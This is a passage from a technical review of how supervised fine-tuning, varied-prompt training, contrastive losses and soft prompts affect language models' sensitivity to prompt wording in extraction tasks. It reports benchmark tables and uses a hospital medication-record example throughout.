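| Computer science, untuned | 61.1 | 60.2 | 52.8 |
| Computer science, tuned | 85.8 | 80.9 | 63.2 |
| Chemistry, untuned | 55.5 | 58.1 | 63.2 |
| Chemistry, tuned | 84.1 | 79.3 | 80.5 |

The F1 gain in computer science fell from 24.7 points on similar texts to 10.4 on the new schema, and in chemistry it fell from 28.6 to 17.3. Tuning therefore taught the model something general about extraction as well as the details of its training schemas. The same annotation process produced the first two test sets and part of the training data, so some of the larger gains may come from the model learning that process's conventions. F1 does not separate invented entities from missed ones.

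Examples in the prompt still helped after tuning. When the software retrieved solved examples that used the new schema, the tuned computer science model's F1 rose from 63.2 to 68.0. This required labelled examples for that schema, but if a public collection already exists, far fewer people have to write them than for a new round of training.

Training on a narrow set of schemas can also hurt performance. Zhou and colleagues' model scored 16.0 on restaurant queries when trained only on human-labelled datasets from other domains, and 31.7 when trained on ChatGPT's much more varied labels. Averaged over all seven test sets, however, the model trained on human labels scored higher, at 57.2 compared with 53.4.

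A hospital that tunes a model on the five fields of the aspirin example and later adds a sixth, for allergies, is in a similar position. The model learned from the training notes when to leave the dose empty, but it had no examples of an empty allergy field. Before using the new field, the hospital should run the model on notes that do not mention allergies and count how often it fills in the field.

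## Does supervised fine-tuning reduce sensitivity to wording?

Murin expects fine-tuning to make a model less sensitive to wording, because training stores the task in the model's weights. The opposite is also plausible, since a model may be trained on only one prompt, which could tie the new behaviour to that prompt. This matters when the prompt has to change after training, for example when a hospital adds a field for allergies.

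The training loss cannot show whether fine-tuning has reduced sensitivity to wording. Suppose training raises the probability of null for the missing aspirin dose from 0.40 to 0.95 under the hospital's prompt. Under a reworded prompt, the probability might also rise to 0.95 or stay at 0.40, but the loss would be the same because it doesn't include that prompt. Telling these cases apart requires testing the model with other wordings.

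### A before-and-after test on search results

Choi ran the most direct test, measuring sensitivity as the standard deviation $S$ of scores across paraphrased instructions. The models judged whether a passage answers a search query and could output only "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". This task is not extraction, so there were no absent fields to fill.

Choi tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes with LoRA on 10,000 pairs of queries and passages. Each training run used one fixed instruction, which was either short or included a detailed definition of relevance. Choi then tested every model with the same ten paraphrases, none of which matched a training instruction exactly. The score was nDCG@10, which measures the quality of the top ten search results on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the mean score and $S$, and the figures for tuned models are averages of three training runs.

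| Model | Before tuning | Tuned on the short instruction | Tuned on the detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.3745 / 0.0905 | 0.5244 / 0.0265 | 0.5015 / 0.0299 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.6383 / 0.0332 | 0.7240 / 0.0143 | 0.7096 / 0.0152 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.7096 / 0.0126 | 0.7405 / 0.0086 | 0.7293 / 0.0189 |

For the two smaller models, tuning reduced sensitivity by 54% to 71%. Before tuning, the smallest model scored between 0.200 and 0.475, depending on the paraphrase. After tuning on the short instruction, it scored at least 0.480 with every paraphrase.

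The 8B model was already fairly stable before fine-tuning. Its sensitivity fell after training on the short instruction and rose after training on the detailed one, but the 95% confidence interval for each change includes zero. The two tuned versions differed reliably from each other, by 0.0103 (95% confidence interval 0.0021 to 0.0173), and in the same direction in all three training runs. A version trained on a third instruction, intermediate in detail, differed from the short-instruction version by almost the same amount. The three instructions vary in both length and explicitness, so the experiment does not show which property matters.

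Choi repeated the test on two models of similar size from other developers. For Gemma-2-9B, $S$ fell from 0.0086 to 0.0059 after training with the short instruction and to 0.0083 with the detailed one. For Mistral-7B, it fell from 0.0174 to 0.0165 and 0.0155, respectively. Neither model showed a reliable difference between training instructions. Mistral started out more sensitive than Qwen3 8B, but tuning reduced its sensitivity by only 5% to 11%, so high initial sensitivity does not guarantee a large reduction.

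The method of scoring can also affect the conclusion. In a second task, Qwen3 8B judged whether products matched a shopper's query. Choi scored it by free generation, where the model writes a label, and by forced choice, where the software picks the more probable label. The table gives $S$ for each method:

| Scoring | Before tuning | Tuned on instruction 1 | Tuned on instruction 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
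| Free generation | 0.0121 | 0.0141 | 0.0171 |
| Forced choice | 0.0136 | 0.0119 | 0.0138 |

Tuning appeared to increase sensitivity under free generation but not under forced choice. Formatting errors cannot explain this, because 99.8% of the generated labels were valid. But the differences may be noise. The accuracies before tuning are all multiples of 1/600, which suggests a test of about 600 items, and Choi gives confidence intervals only for the passage task.

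The product test included the training instructions among its ten prompts, so it can show whether a model is more accurate with the wording it was trained on. With free generation, accuracy on instruction 1 was 70.3% for the model trained on it and 68.8% for the model trained on instruction 10. On instruction 10, the model trained on it scored 69.6% and the model trained on instruction 1 scored 68.3%. Forced choice shows a similar advantage of about one point. Unless these differences are also noise, each model did slightly better with its training prompt.

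### One training prompt or many

Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, found a much stronger dependence on prompt wording. They trained small models to act in text-based simulations, for instance by doing household tasks. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, rather than SFT on labelled answers. Their four prompts gave the same information in different orders, layouts and phrasings.

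After training on one prompt, two Flan-T5 models completed over 90% of the household tasks, compared with at most 45% before. When the experimenters switched to a prompt in ordinary prose, success rates fell by more than 30%. If the drop was close to 30%, the models still did better than before training, so training on one prompt also improved performance under the other wordings, but by less.

*Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) describes a similar pattern in models trained on many tasks at once. For the study, 36 graduate students wrote instructions for 75 tasks. Three families of models consistently did worse with instructions they had not been trained on.

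An obvious remedy is to vary the prompt during training. In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) had ten language models write candidate prompts and set aside one in nine of these prompts for testing. Training uses a randomly chosen prompt for a fixed number of steps, then switches to another. The method needs no extra labelled data. For example, a hospital could pair the same aspirin note and the same correct record with dozens of prompt wordings.

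Wei and colleagues tested the method with LLaMA3-8B on five sets of reasoning and reading questions. The table gives averages over the five sets, in percentage points:

| Training prompt | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 61.2 | 8.4 |
| One prompt written by a person | 81.9 | 4.8 |
| The prompt with the best accuracy on the training set | 80.3 | 3.6 |
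| One prompt chosen by an optimiser, ZOPO | 83.3 | 3.6 |
| Many prompts (PAFT) | 87.6 | 1.6 |

Wei and colleagues found that training on many prompts gave the highest accuracy and the smallest spread. Training on the single human-written prompt also reduced the spread on all five sets compared with the untuned model, so their table does not support their conclusion that training on a fixed prompt significantly undermines robustness. The reduction was much smaller than with varied prompts, particularly on Winogrande, where the standard deviation was 11.8 before tuning, 8.0 after training on one prompt and 0.8 after training on many.

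Some of the spread before tuning may have come from unusable answers. Winogrande questions have two options, so random guessing would get about 50% right, but the untuned model averaged only 45%. If it often failed to answer in the required form, tuning helped partly by teaching it that form, as in several of the extraction studies described earlier.

### Training on pairs of paraphrases

Varied prompts teach a model that two instructions mean the same thing only indirectly, by pairing both with the same answers. Contrastive training adds this to the loss. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, applied it to Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. For each training example, they made a copy with a paraphrased instruction. They also selected examples with the same instruction but a different input and answer. The extra loss is

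$$L_{\text{ctr}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(h,\,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(h,\,h^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\cos(h,\,h_j^-)/\tau}}$$

where $h$ is the model's internal vector for the original example, $h^+$ the vector for the paraphrased copy, $h_j^-$ the vectors for the examples with different inputs, and $\tau$ a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss is low when $h$ is close to $h^+$ and far from every $h_j^-$.

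For the aspirin note, this would pull together the note's vectors under two wordings and push away the vector for a note that states a dose. Without the second part, a model could reach a low loss by giving every input the same vector, which would make it completely insensitive to wording but useless for extraction.

Yan and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training on the same data and found that it raised accuracy by 2.5% on average. The standard deviation across instructions fell from 11.0 to 5.9 points for recognising paraphrases and from 9.2 to 3.9 for judging grammar, but only from 3.7 to 3.5 for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Fields that require judgment, such as smoking status, are probably more like the last task, so they may gain less.

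Aissi and colleagues also tried a contrastive loss and tested it with a fifth prompt that the models had not seen in training. Their three models completed 76% to 92% of the household tasks with the contrastive loss, compared with 66% to 80% after ordinary training on all four prompts.

In the smallest model, the internal vectors for one situation under two different prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.38, while those for different situations under the same prompt had a similarity of 0.99. The model's representation depended more on the prompt's format than on its content. Training on all four prompts made the success rates more even but left the similarity for the same situation under different prompts almost unchanged, at 0.37. The contrastive loss raised that similarity to 0.81.

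Two other methods work on the same principle. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* adds a penalty when a paraphrase changes the model's output probabilities, and found consistent but modest improvements. *RoParQ* (2025) trains models to answer paraphrased questions consistently, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the paper's consistency metric from 2.19 to 2.63. Neither paper tested its method on extraction.

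### Extraction models trained on varied schemas

In extraction, the closest equivalent is to vary the schema during training. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023), in *GoLLIE*, tuned Code-LLaMA to follow the guidelines that human annotators use. Their prompt presents each type of entity or event as a piece of Python code with a name, a definition and a few example values. To stop the model from relying on familiar names, the training software changed the prompts in several ways:

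- It replaced some names with placeholders such as "LABEL_1".
- It used paraphrases of the definitions, written by another language model.
- It shuffled the order of the types.
- It removed some types from both the prompt and the correct output.
- It drew five example values at random from a pool of ten.

On schemas from outside the training data, the 7-billion-parameter model had an average F1 of 55.3, compared with 42.3 for a version trained without guidelines. The variations in wording contributed little to this gain. F1 was 54.6 without placeholders, 54.8 without paraphrases and 55.9 without shuffling, none of which was a statistically significant change from 55.3. Removing the example values lowered F1 to 49.9.

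Training on varied wording may still reduce sensitivity, because these results measure accuracy on new schemas, not how much the output changes when someone rewords a definition. Two models, one trained with paraphrases and one without, could have the same F1 but differ in how stable their records are.

On the schemas used in training, the guidelines made almost no difference, with the version that had them averaging 73.0 and the version without them 73.3. Sainz and colleagues explain that the version without guidelines had learned them implicitly from the labelled examples. This supports the idea that training stores a task in the weights, at least for familiar schemas.

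A model that relies on its training may also ignore a new definition. One of the test schemas had a separate type for political parties, but the model often labelled parties as organisations, as in its training data. Low sensitivity to wording can therefore mean either that the model applies the prompt's definitions consistently or that it ignores them. Suppose a hospital tunes a model to answer "yes" only for current smokers, then edits the prompt to include former smokers. A model that ignores the edit would have an $S$ close to zero across paraphrases, but it would record former smokers incorrectly.

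Zhou and colleagues give one example of UniversalNER's sensitivity to label names. The version trained on short names for entity types sometimes missed entities when given a different name with a similar meaning. A version trained on definitions was less sensitive to rewording but scored lower on their main benchmark. Because this is a single example, it does not show how often either version fails.

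No published study seems to have tested an extraction model on the same reworded prompts before and after tuning. A hospital could do this by keeping five reworded prompts out of training, then running them on the same notes with an untuned model, a model tuned on one prompt and a model tuned on many. It would compare the resulting records field by field. A sixth prompt with a deliberately changed rule would show whether the tuned models still follow instructions.

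### Soft prompts

Soft prompts are trained vectors that replace the written instruction, so they avoid the problem of wording. In the basic form, training adjusts only these vectors, not the model's weights. The developer still has to choose the number of vectors and their starting values, which can be random or copied from the vectors for words such as "drug" and "dose".

*Extracting Knowledge From Scientific Texts on Patient-Derived Cancer Models* (Yao, Perova and colleagues, 2025) compared soft and written prompts on 100 abstracts with 15 types of entity. LLaMA3.2-3B had an exact-match F1 of 7.1 with a written prompt and five examples, and 46.7 with a soft prompt of 30 vectors, close to the 50.5 of GPT-4o with a written prompt.

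However, the comparison changed the output format as well as the prompt. With the written prompt, the model had to copy each sentence and insert tags around the entities, while the soft-prompt version trained a classifier to label each token. The 3B model found only 4% of the entities with the written prompt, which suggests that it had trouble with the tagging format. With soft prompts, models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters all scored between 45.6 and 46.7, so the switch to classification may explain much of the gain.

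How well a soft prompt works can depend on its starting values. Yao and colleagues first tried a related method called P-tuning, which did not always reach a good solution, perhaps because it started from random vectors. They then used vectors copied from the names of the entity types. *Concentrate Attention* (2024) tested five kinds of starting values on classifying opinions as positive or negative. Accuracy ranged from 62.0% to 67.3%, and a modified training method reduced the standard deviation from 2.3 points to 1.1. This variation is easier to control than variation in wording, because the developer can compare several soft prompts on validation data and keep the best one.

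The number of vectors matters too. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Tuning or Prompt Tuning?*, found that varying the number from 8 to 128 changed F1 by 1% to 2% when their models extracted social factors that affect health. These models mark where a value starts and ends in the note, so they cannot return words that the note does not contain.

They also tested whether models trained on notes from one institution worked on notes from another. The table gives F1 for their largest model, GatorTron-8.9B:

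| Method | Same institution | Different institution |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt, weights trained | 84.8 | 81.4 |
| Soft prompt, weights trained | 86.1 | 81.5 |
| Soft prompt, weights frozen | 85.9 | 83.0 |

With frozen weights, the model lost 2.9 points on the new notes, compared with 4.7 when training also changed the weights. Peng and colleagues suggest that changing the weights may overfit the model to one institution's notes. But frozen weights worked well only in large models. When extracting drug information, freezing the weights lowered F1 by 4.5 points in a model with 345 million parameters and by only 0.2 in the largest model.

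None of these studies tested soft prompts with renamed fields or a new input layout. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which soft prompts made models more sensitive to changes in the accompanying text. So if a hospital places a written schema after the soft prompt, renaming a field could change the records. The hospital should test such edits as it would with any other prompt, and retrain the vectors if the records get worse.
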